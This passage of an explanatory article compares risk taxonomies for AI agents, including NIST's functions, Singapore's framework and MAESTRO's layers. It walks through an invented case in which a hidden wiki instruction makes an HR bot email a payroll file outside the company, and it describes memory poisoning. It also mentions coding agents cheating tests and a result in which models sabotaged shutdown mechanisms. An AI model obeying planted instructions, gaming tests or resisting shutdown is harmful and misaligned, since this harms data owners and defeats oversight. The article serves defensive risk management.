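# Taxonomies of risk for agentic AI systems: sorting by governance function or by technical layer

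## What is a risk taxonomy for AI agents, and what should it do?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot asked about last month's sales writes a reply, while an agent can open the spreadsheets, run the analysis, make a slide and email it to the team. A risk taxonomy for agents is a set of categories for what can go wrong in such a system, with a stated rule for sorting risks into them. Several have appeared since 2025. Some group risks by the management activity that deals with them, some by the part of the system where they arise, and some by attack, cause or capability. The choice of grouping affects who examines a risk and what they look for.

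### The parts of an agent

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore, divides an agent into a model, instructions, tools and memory. The model reads text and works out the next step. The instructions set the agent's role and its limits. Tools are outside programs or services the agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment system. Memory is information the agent stores for use in later steps or sessions.

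An agent also needs ordinary software to run the loop. This software hands the model's chosen action to a tool, collects the result, feeds it back to the model and repeats until the task ends. Many systems add other agents, which take on subtasks and exchange messages. Khoo and colleagues put these connections, along with access rights and monitoring, under the design of the whole system.

The discussion paper *Securing Agentic AI* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents and "AI agent" for one model with tools, but acknowledges that no clear line separates agents from other AI systems. Below, "agent" refers to both a single agent and a group of coordinated agents.

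An agent has the same faults as a chatbot, and its extra parts add more. A person reads a chatbot's bad answer before anything happens and may catch the mistake, but an agent can act on a bad decision, such as sending a payment, before anyone checks it. Agents can behave badly without an attacker's involvement. For example, *Securing Agentic AI* mentions coding agents that try to pass tests by cheating instead of doing the task. Attackers also have a powerful way to manipulate agents through prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction although no authorised person gave it.

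Memory lets bad text affect an agent after the conversation in which it arrived has ended. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026), a practitioner's article on operational risk, describes a hypothetical attacker who feeds false product information into a customer-service database. Over time, the agent "learns" that a competitor's product is better and starts recommending it.

Of the things agents add, ordinary security tools handle delegated authority worst. An agent uses accounts and permissions that someone has given it, so its harmful actions look the same as its useful ones to a mail server or a bank. Responsibility for the result is also harder to assign, because one company may build the model, another may supply the software for building and running agents, and a third may decide what data the agent reads. *Securing Agentic AI* concludes that none of them can guarantee the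 system's security alone.

### From cause to harm

The same paper gives an invented example in which a company's HR chatbot reads the internal wiki to answer staff questions. An attacker edits a page about laptop setup and hides an instruction in it to export last month's file and email it to a certain address when someone asks about payroll. Later, an employee asks how to check a payslip from a laptop. The bot retrieves the page, follows the hidden instruction and emails the file outside the company. No firewall reacts, since the bot used a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

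It is tempting to file the whole episode under "prompt injection". That names only the cause.

| Term | Meaning | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Something that could cause harm: an attacker, a fault or the agent's own behaviour | The person who wants the payroll file |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets a threat take effect | The attacker can edit the wiki; the model does not separate page text from instructions; the email tool accepts outside addresses |
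| Cause | What sets the event off | The hidden instruction, once the employee's question brings it up |
| Risk event | The thing that goes wrong | The payroll file leaves the company |
| Harm | What follows for people or the organisation | Staff lose their privacy; the company may face claims |
| Control | A measure that prevents, detects or limits a risk event | Tighter edit rights, an email tool that sends only to company addresses, a human check on payroll exports |

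The separation helps when someone has to choose a control. Screening the company's wiki for hidden instructions would block this route, but the file could still leak because of a hostile email or because the model picked the wrong recipient. Limiting the email tool to internal addresses would keep the model from emailing the file outside the company, even though the injection would still mislead it.

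Financial firms already sort their operational losses this way. ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020), which an industry body compiled from the categories of 50 firms, follows a "bow tie" model, in which several causes lead to one event and that event has several impacts. Politano applies the scheme to agents. Causes may overlap and every material impact is recorded, but each incident gets a single primary event, so nobody counts the same loss twice. Engineering and security teams are responsible for the causes, and business managers are responsible for the events.

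Picking that one event can be hard. Politano separates "unauthorized execution" from "autonomous policy violation" by whether an adversary redirected the agent, so the definition of the event again depends on its cause. Another rule separates data exfiltration from data leakage by whether the data crossed the trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The payroll case fits the descriptions of both unauthorized execution and data exfiltration, and neither rule determines which to pick. Politano grants that complex incidents call for judgement, but simple ones seem to require it too.

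### Taxonomies, frameworks, ranked lists and threat models

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) define a taxonomy $T$ as a set of dimensions $D_1, \dots, D_n$. Each dimension $D_i$ consists of two or more characteristics $C_{i1}, \dots, C_{ik_i}$, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension.

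Suppose someone sorts risk events by where the cause arises (model, data, tools or infrastructure) and by whether an attacker is at work (yes or no). That gives $4 \times 2 = 8$ categories. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder goes under "model" and "no". The payroll leak goes under "yes", but its cause could be classed as "data", because of the wiki page, or as "tools", because the permissive email tool contributed just as much. The scheme is not a taxonomy in the strict sense until it has a rule for deciding such cases.

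Nickerson and colleagues note that writers often use "taxonomy" and "framework" interchangeably. For agents, it helps to distinguish the two. A framework is a broader body of guidance that may contain a taxonomy, a process, a list of controls or all three. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another is the scheme by Khoo and colleagues, which starts with an agent's parts and capabilities, moves through failure modes and hazards, and ends with controls. They state that their division between failure modes and hazards is an aid to finding risks, not a rigid taxonomic principle.

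A ranked list picks out the most pressing problems. The best-known example for agents is a Top 10 from OWASP, a software-security project. A threat model describes the risks to one particular system. For the HR bot, it would trace the path from wiki to model to email tool and mark which controls could block it. A threat model can take its categories from a general taxonomy, as in MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method that works through an agent's technical layers, but the path it traces is specific to that bot.

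### Two meanings of "function"

In risk management, a governance function is a kind of activity that people in an organisation carry out, such as setting policy, measuring a risk or responding to an incident. In software, a function is something the program does, such as an agent's planning or remembering, and developers speak of "function calling" when a model calls a tool. From here on, "sorting by function" means sorting by the organisation's activities, not the software's. In the payroll case, reviewing who may edit the wiki belongs to a governance function, while retrieving the laptop page is something the software does.

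When Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies or typologies, they found that some presented plain lists as taxonomies, including lists of functions that someone has to perform. A list of functions classifies risks only if a rule assigns each risk to a function.

### The tests of a good taxonomy

A taxonomy needs one principle of division. Nickerson and colleagues call this the meta-characteristic and say the designer should derive it from the taxonomy's purpose. In their example of classifying computers, a buyer who cares about processing power needs categories based on processor and memory, while a buyer who cares about everyday use needs categories based on the interface and how many applications can run at once. Neither scheme is the correct one, but mixing principles causes categories to overlap. If a list of agent risks includes "prompt injection, data layer,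 reputational damage", it mixes a cause, a place and a harm, and the payroll leak belongs under all three.

The categories should also cover the whole field and not overlap. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, made these the first two of six requirements and found that the security lists of their day did not meet them. A virus may contain a logic bomb, so a list with separate entries for viruses and logic bombs has overlapping categories. Attackers also combine methods, so even a list without overlapping terms would put one attack in several places. Howard and Longstaff were also wary of "other" categories, as a sign that the named ones may not be exhaustive.

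European banking law shows what is needed to meet both demands. The European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025) sets out seven types of loss event and 26 categories beneath them. Where firms had been placing one category under several event types, the EBA split it so that each part belonged to only one type. The scheme became law through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which has been in force since 23 September, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's notice *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). Each recorded loss gets one event type and one category. The scheme also includes attributes, which are labels that may overlap and need not cover everything.

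If the payroll leak cost a bank money, it would probably count as external fraud, in the category "data theft and manipulation". It would also carry the attribute for cyber-related technology risk, and the one for third-party risk if the failure was in a vendor's service. The single category lets a supervisor add up losses, while the attributes record information that the category alone would leave out.

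Even this scheme is slightly inconsistent with its own rules. It uses more than one principle of division, since its two fraud types are defined by who acted and "damage to physical assets" by what was damaged. The European Commission also rules out any residual category, yet one of the 26 categories covers breaches of law that don't fit under the others, which looks like a residual category.

A taxonomy should lead different people to put the same item in the same category. Howard and Longstaff ask for this explicitly, but Nickerson and colleagues leave it out of their five criteria for a useful taxonomy, which are that it be concise, able to tell objects apart, comprehensive, open to extension and explanatory. This omission is serious for any taxonomy that several teams or firms will share. When the EBA consulted on its draft taxonomy in 2024, ORX doubted that the categories were exclusive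 and exhaustive, and warned that inconsistent use across firms could make the data seem more accurate than it was. The EBA has since amended the text, so these criticisms may not apply to the final version.

Analysts can easily classify the same incident differently, though. One might put the payroll leak under data theft, and another under improper disclosure of confidential information. A third might choose the category for errors in a model's design, which may cover AI errors, because the bot mistook a web page for an instruction. Two people classifying the same twenty past incidents would be enough for a first test of whether a taxonomy has this problem.

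The last test is whether the taxonomy helps with a stated decision. Nickerson and colleagues could offer no sufficient condition for usefulness except that others use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular. Naming the decision avoids this circularity. Deciding which team has to fix a problem calls for different categories from calculating last year's losses, and both differ from deciding what to test before launch. A taxonomy built for one of these purposes can still be good even if it works badly for another.

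Few taxonomies get this much care. Nickerson and colleagues could not identify a stated method in 30 of the 73 papers they reviewed. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers were applying Nickerson and colleagues' 2013 method inconsistently and without transparency. Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short somewhere, because it approximates a messy reality. So when a taxonomy fails a test, that is a reason to ask whether the decision at hand depends on what the test measures.

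### Why a ranked list can fail the tests and still help

A Top 10 list cannot cover every risk, and one incident can easily match two or three entries. Howard and Longstaff cite the security researcher Cohen's view that the number of possible problems is potentially infinite, so any list can serve only a limited purpose.

A reader may need a taxonomy only for a limited purpose. A developer with a week left before launch wants to know what to check first, and a short list of pressing problems answers that better than a complete scheme whose categories all look equally important. *Securing Agentic AI* lists the volume of security advice among the major challenges in protecting agents. Politano uses the OWASP list as a starting set of causes, without treating it as complete, and bases the counts on a separate set of events. Incident-response teams also work with loose categories. Trusted Introducer's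 *Incident Classification Taxonomy* warns that its classes are not exclusive, and advises organisations to use the main ones when they exchange reports because the finer ones would cause confusion.

Using such a list as a taxonomy causes problems. If the payroll leak is recorded under both prompt injection and tool misuse, the year's total counts it twice. An agent can also pass all ten checks and still fail in a way the list doesn't cover.

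## How do frameworks sort agent risks by governance function?

Frameworks that sort by governance function start with the work an organisation has to do to manage risk. NIST wrote two of the best-known frameworks. Researchers at UC Berkeley have adapted one of them to agents, and Singapore has written its own framework. The functions are categories of work, and the risks are mostly listed separately, so one risk usually falls under several functions.

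### The four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions, each split into categories and then subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result the organisation should achieve.

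| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policy, risk tolerance and responsibilities; keeps an inventory of its AI systems; plans for suppliers' failures | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system's purpose, setting, scope, parts and likely impacts, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system before launch and monitors it in use, for safety, security, privacy, fairness and other qualities | 4 | 22 |
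| Manage | Ranks the risks, chooses a response to each, and handles incidents, recovery and shutdown | 4 | 13 |

For example, the category Map 3 covers what the system can do and what people will use it for. One of its five subcategories, Map 3.5, covers processes for human oversight.

Govern runs through the other three functions. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern, then move to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but allows any order once Govern is in place. It also lets organisations use only some of the subcategories and warns against treating them as a checklist.

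The functions overlap by design. Suppliers' software is covered by Govern 6 (have a policy for it), Map 4 (work out its risks) and Manage 3 (keep monitoring it). No rule assigns supplier risk to only one of these, so under a strict definition of a taxonomy, the functions classify activities rather than risks.

The framework has no separate category for agents either. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that agents fall under the framework's general definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, with varying levels of autonomy. The word "outputs" is an awkward fit for actions such as making a payment or deleting a folder.

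### One risk through all four functions

Suppose the HR chatbot from the payroll case has the job of answering staff questions from the wiki and emailing the answers to staff. Its account can also export payroll files and send email to any address. If $P$ is the set of permissions the bot holds and $N$ the set its task needs, the excess is $E = P \setminus N$:

- $P$ = {read the wiki, email staff, email outsiders, export payroll files}
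- $N$ = {read the wiki, email staff}
- $E$ = {email outsiders, export payroll files}

The attacker's hidden instruction needed both permissions in $E$, so removing either would have blocked that route. None of NIST's 72 subcategories mentions agents or permissions, so the organisation has to decide how their general wording applies to this case.

Most of the Govern work comes before anyone looks at this bot. Managers decide how much review an AI system needs, given the organisation's tolerance for risk (Govern 1.3), and could include a rule on who may give an agent access to personal data. They enter the bot in the inventory of AI systems (1.6), make someone responsible for its risks (2.1) and define who oversees it (3.2). If a vendor supplies the bot, they also need a policy on risks from third parties (6.1). These steps establish who is responsible for removing a permission, but they don't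 reveal which permissions are excessive.

The team should find the excess under Map. It writes down what the bot is for (Map 1.1) and the scope of its use (3.3), which together give $N$. It also documents the controls on each component (4.2) and, if it does so accurately, will record that the email tool accepts any address. It then estimates the likelihood and size of the impact (5.1). Here a wiki that many people can edit raises the likelihood, and salary data raises the impact. $N$ is the hardest part to determine. A team can list the needs of a bot that answers from one wiki, but an agent that chooses its own steps may need a permission nobody foresaw, which tempts teams to grant everything in advance.

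Under Measure, the team checks what the bot can do in practice. For a security evaluation (Measure 2.7), the team could plant a harmless instruction on a wiki page and see whether the bot tries to export a file. Someone other than the bot's front-line developers should take part in regular assessments (1.3). Once the bot is running, the team monitors its behaviour (2.4), and logs would show which permissions it never uses. Those probably belong to $E$, although a permission needed only for the annual accounts may go unused for eleven months.

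Under NIST's Manage function, the organisation decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk (Manage 1.3). Limiting email to company addresses would mitigate the risk, and removing the export permission would avoid the payroll part of it. A contract that makes the vendor pay for leaks would transfer some of the cost. Accepting the risk would be hard to defend, because the bot has no use for payroll exports. The organisation also records any remaining risk (1.4), makes sure someone can switch the bot off (2.4) and, if a leak happens, tells the people it affects (4.3).

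### Has NIST revised the framework?

In August 2026, NIST's site still carried version 1.0, with a notice that a new version was in progress. The White House had told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

If NIST deletes Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, the framework could also lose guidance relevant to agents. The category includes Govern 3.2, which covers who does what when people and AI systems work together and who oversees the system. It is one of the few subcategories that deal directly with human oversight, so NIST would need to move it elsewhere to keep it.

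Most additions since 2023 have been profiles, which adapt a framework to one technology or sector. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

### The twelve risks of the Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile adds what the four functions lack, a list of named risks. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, gives the twelve as:

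- information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too much on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that arrive with suppliers' parts

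The profile also has more than 200 suggested actions, according to ClearPoint Strategy's *NIST AI RMF Explained*. Each action belongs to a subcategory of the framework and has labels showing which of the twelve risks it addresses. A privacy officer can collect the actions labeled "data privacy" from all four functions, while a test team can check the labels on the Measure actions to see which risks its tests should cover.

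The twelve risks don't follow a single principle of division. Confabulation is something a model does, a loss of privacy is a harm, and the value chain is a place where faults enter. The payroll leak would get at least two labels, data privacy and information security. This overlap matters less here than it would in a count of losses, because the labels only help people find risk-management actions. A bigger limitation for agents is that none of the twelve risks is about a system taking an action. Excess permissions would probably go under information security, alongside many problems unrelated to agents.

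### The Cybersecurity Framework and its draft AI profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) has six functions. An organisation sets its cybersecurity strategy and policy (Govern), works out what systems it has and what threatens them (Identify), puts safeguards in place (Protect), looks for attacks (Detect), deals with the ones it finds (Respond) and restores what they damaged (Recover).

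Both frameworks have a function named Govern, but they divide the rest differently. The AI framework puts incident response and recovery together under Manage, while the cybersecurity framework gives each its own function. After a payroll leak, for example, cutting off the bot's account and restoring a safe version of the bot would both fall under Manage in the AI framework, but under Respond and Recover, respectively, in the cybersecurity framework.

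Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply the six functions to AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), as the draft itself is headed, keeps the framework's functions, categories and subcategories and crosses them with three focus areas, which NIST (2025) calls Secure, Defend and Thwart:

- Secure is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* mentions power grids that balance loads with AI, and customer service.
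- Defend is about using AI in the organisation's own cyber defence.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI.

Each subcategory gets a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3 in each focus area, so the same task can have different priorities depending on its purpose. For example, controlling who can log in to a system could matter more for protecting the organisation's own agents than for using AI to spot intruders. The areas also overlap, since an agent that sorts security alerts is both a tool under Defend and a system that needs protection under Secure. Excess permissions would be especially dangerous in an agent with access to the whole network.

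NIST published the profile on 16 December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft" and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, but no later version appears to have come out, and NIST may still change the profile's priorities. Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) stresses that the profile replaces no existing framework, but suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

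### Control overlays for agents

A function describes the kind of work an organisation should do, but someone still has to choose the controls. NIST has a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls that experts have tailored from that catalogue, with extra guidance. For the HR bot, an overlay could specify which access controls to apply once the team has found the excess permissions.

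No such overlay exists for agents yet. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases after an update on 20 October 2026. The only overlay text on the page was an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify).

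The October update changed the project's name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST now uses "SI agents" for what it previously called "AI agents".

### The Berkeley profile

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote it, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile keeps NIST's functions and numbering and adds guidance for agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical commentary, describes several of the additions.

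| Subcategory | NIST's text (2023) | Berkeley's addition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Map 3.3 | Document the intended scope of the application | Recognise that an agent's scope can grow or shrink with its objectives |
| Map 3.5 | Document the processes for human oversight | Set checkpoints that trigger after a certain time without supervision, after a certain number of calls to other software, or when a request falls outside the agent's scope |
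| Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 | Retire systems safely; be able to switch off one that departs from its intended use | Shut the agent down automatically when it crosses a threshold, keep a manual shutdown as a last resort, and stop the agent from getting round either |

The profile has an autonomy scale from L0 to L5. For tools, it recommends permissions based on the agent's role and on least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs ($P = N$ in the notation above). Madkour and colleagues also advise organisations to treat agents as untrusted, because tests have shown that models can subvert controls. They cite a result in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 tests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) groups the profile with MAESTRO because both consider how an agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

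The Stanford commentary objects that the checkpoints come too late, because an agent may already have made the decisions that matter by its hundredth call. This is a fair criticism of triggers that count calls or minutes. It is weaker against the trigger for out-of-scope requests, since the software that runs an agent handles each tool call separately and can hold one back until a person approves it. The commentary also points out that shutting down one agent doesn't stop others that already have work and access keys from it. That objection is harder to answer, and it suggests that a shutdown plan should cover every agent and credential involved in the task. Its author is promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, which may explain why the commentary criticizes the profile's controls so harshly while calling the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents.

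### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. The current version is 1.5, from May 2026 with an update on 5 June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, doesn't use NIST's functions but has four "dimensions" that are also kinds of work:

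1. Assess the risks and set limits before deployment.
2. Make people accountable for the agent.
3. Put technical controls and processes in place.
4. Help end users act responsibly.

Like NIST, IMDA lists the risks separately. It names five types of bad outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. The payroll leak fits two of these types.

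The framework's most useful idea for agents is to separate action-space from autonomy. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A coding agent that can search and read any file on its own, but can't change anything, has high autonomy and a small action-space. One that can browse the web and edit files, but needs approval at every step, has low autonomy and a large action-space. Excess permissions are a problem of action-space, so asking a person to approve more steps doesn't remove them.

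For tools, IMDA recommends least privilege and prefers limits enforced by software. Blocking a tool is a stronger limit than instructing the agent not to use it. Permissions should expire, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on. Each agent should also have its own identity, with a person, a department or a supervising agent answerable for it. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This is a useful upper limit but weaker than least privilege, since a payroll manager's assistant could have every permission the manager has without breaking the rule.

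IMDA suggests limiting agents' autonomy by giving them a fixed procedure for routine work. For oversight, it wants a human to give approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when the agent does something unusual. If the approval system fails, actions that need approval should be refused by default.

IMDA also asks organisations to monitor their human reviewers, because reviewers who see hundreds of requests may start approving them automatically. It proposes tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving requests without checking them, or that the agent rarely proposes bad actions. Adding a few deliberately bad requests to the queue would help to distinguish the two.

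Companies contributed case studies to version 1.5, and one shows how an organisation can turn the first dimension into a sorting rule. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

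| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Unlike NIST's functions, this scheme places each type of request in a single tier, which determines how much the agent may do. But the boundaries between tiers are not always clear. Granting an access request changes someone's permissions, so it could belong in tier 1 or tier 3. Dayos also counts everything in tier 1 as fully reversible. If a password reset goes to the wrong person, an engineer can reverse the reset but not the disclosure of what that person read in the meantime.

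## How do frameworks sort agent risks by technical layer?

A layer scheme divides the agent's architecture into levels, such as the model, the data and the servers, and places each risk at the level where it arises. In the payroll case, the hidden instruction reached the bot through a wiki page it retrieved, so the risk would fall under data, regardless of who was responsible for checking the wiki.

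### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The paper first compares six older methods of threat modelling, including STRIDE, which sorts threats into types such as spoofing and tampering. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but says it doesn't cover poisoned training data or the effects of several agents interacting.

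| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model at the core of the agent | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave when someone activates it |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores (which find text by similarity of meaning) and retrieval pipelines | An attacker puts malicious content into the material the agent retrieves |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software toolkits for building agents | A library in the toolkit contains malicious code |
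| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud or in-house machines that run the agent | An attacker uses the machines to mine cryptocurrency |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tools for testing and monitoring agents | False monitoring data hides an incident from the security team |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the layers, including AI agents that do security work | An attacker gets past a security agent undetected |
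| 7. Agent ecosystem | The setting in which agents meet users, business applications and other agents | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |

The same kind of attack can appear in several layers. Denial of service has an entry in each of layers 2 to 5, because an attacker can overload a database, a framework, a server or a testing system. This is consistent with sorting risks by where they occur. Listing training data poisoning under both layer 1 and layer 2 is harder to justify, since this is one attack on one set of data.

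None of the seven lists has a separate entry for prompt injection. Huang mentions it only later in the post, as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of input. A team analysing the payroll leak would have to combine related entries, probably the corrupted retrieval pipeline in layer 2 and tool misuse, which Huang puts in layer 7.

### Why security and compliance crosses the other layers

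Huang calls layer 6, security, a "vertical" layer because its controls have to work inside all the others. The HR bot's owners could add security controls that restrict who edits the wiki (layer 2), make the agent's software refuse outside email addresses (layer 3) and limit what the bot's account can reach on the server (layer 4). If security were an ordinary layer, the scheme would have to separate each control from the part it protects.

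The threats listed under layer 6 cover less than this description. All seven concern AI agents that do security work, such as one that misses an intrusion because someone tampered with its data. None concerns an ordinary access rule that is missing or too loose. *MAESTRO Layers*, part of a community playbook for the method, fills this gap by placing login systems, stored passwords and keys, and compliance policies in layer 6.

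### The steps of the method

Huang gives six steps, in this order:

1. Divide the system into parts according to the seven layers, and describe what each agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with.
2. Go through the layers one at a time and adapt each layer's list of threats to the system.
3. Look for threats that pass from one layer to another.
4. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, and rank the threats.
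5. Plan controls for the most important ones.
6. Put the controls in place, watch for new threats and update the model as the system changes.

Step 4 refers to a risk matrix, but the post doesn't include one, so each team has to choose its own scale.

Step 3 covers attack paths that cross layers, which is what the method adds to a set of separate checklists. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and uses that access to put malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). The next update trains the model on that data, which compromises the model (layer 1). A team that examined only the model would find the damage but not how the attacker got in.

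Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, built this idea into TITO, a program that scans an agent's source code. They ran it on an assistant with five tools, including one that executes commands on the host machine. TITO mapped 24 assets and 169 data flows and reported nine threats. One path led from a user's message through the model and the software that selects tools to the tools, with no permission check. Most scanners would flag the risky command but might not show that a stranger's message can trigger it.

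The playbook expands the six steps into ten phases. In phase 2, the team assigns every component to a layer and records the trust boundaries between them (*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*). The playbook's *Overview* matches the phases to NIST's functions: phase 1 to Govern, phase 2 to Map, phases 3 to 6 to Measure, and phases 7 to 10 to Manage. A team can therefore sort its risks by layer while organising its work by function. *Overview* suggests that the method is probably excessive for a single call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

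### What changed in MAESTRO 2

In June 2026, the Alliance released a second version for open peer review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. It takes them from a general architecture for agents, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) divides as follows:

- **Layers 1–3:** infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge
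- **Layers 4–7:** agency, environment and execution
- **Layers 8–10:** governance and accountability

Version 2 also has layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that cut across the rest. In version 1, only security and compliance cut across the others, and monitoring was an ordinary layer. The change makes sense for monitoring, because a team can't work out what an agent did without records from the model, the data store and the tools.

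The word "governance" is easy to misread now that it is part of a layer scheme. NIST's Govern function is work that people do, whereas a layer is part of a system, so a governance layer would more naturally contain the software that carries out a decision, such as a service that refuses any payroll export without a business need. The decision and the software depend on each other, but different people are usually responsible for them.

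The Cloud Security Alliance also doesn't confine governance to its own domain. *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) covers the tools and processes an owner uses to direct and monitor an agent. It describes them as "not a single product, layer, or service", and they are spread across all ten layers. Governance now has its own place in the diagram and is also present everywhere else, as security was in version 1.

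### Where other schemes draw the boundaries

Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, propose another seven-layer scheme, called MAAIS. Its first four layers are parts of a system: infrastructure, data, model, and agent execution. The other three are accountability and trustworthiness, user and access management, and monitoring and audit. These three layers include documentation, human oversight and incident response, which NIST would place under its functions. MAAIS therefore mixes technical layers with governance functions. It also lists controls in each layer, whereas MAESTRO lists threats.

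Arora and Hastings checked the layers' coverage by matching them to 12 attacker tactics from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Every tactic matched at least one layer, and eight matched two. Arora and Hastings call the exercise preliminary, and it doesn't show that the controls would stop an attack.

*The Road to Agentic AI*, by Ciancaglini, Balduzzi and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, uses only four layers: data, orchestration, agent and system. The orchestration layer covers the software that plans the work and selects agents for it, while the agent layer covers those agents and their tools. The framework has no separate layer for security or monitoring.

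| Part of the agent | MAESTRO 1 | MAAIS | Trend Micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Foundation models | Model security | Data |
| Planning software | Agent frameworks | Agent execution and control | Orchestration |
| Logs | Evaluation and observability | Monitoring and audit | Data |
| Login and permissions | Security and compliance | User and access management | System |
| Servers and cloud | Deployment and infrastructure | Infrastructure security | System |

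The MAESTRO column follows the playbook where Huang's text doesn't name the part. The schemes differ most in how they classify the model. Trend Micro groups it with the training data, as something the organisation stores and an attacker might steal or replace. MAESTRO and MAAIS treat it as a component with its own weaknesses. Both views are reasonable, but a team that counted "data risks" under each scheme would get very different totals.

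Trend Micro's scheme also includes a matrix showing whether each attack is open to an outsider or requires control of a particular component, any component in the same layer, or another layer. This helps teams choose which boundary to strengthen first. Ciancaglini and colleagues observe that early agent applications tend not to separate the model, tools, user interface and orchestration clearly, and they advise developers to isolate them. A layer diagram can therefore be partly a recommendation, and a team's own system may have no real boundary where the diagram shows one.

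People who use the same scheme also disagree. Huang's original text lists tool misuse under layer 7, while *MAESTRO Layers* puts it under layer 3. Leath and Huang place the tools in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another. The threat-modelling company IriusRisk allows a component to belong to several layers. An example in its *MAESTRO threat modeling* assigns one language-model component to four layers: foundation models, data operations, evaluation, and security. This may describe the component accurately, but it makes the layers overlapping labels.

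### Is memory data, part of the framework or a layer of its own?

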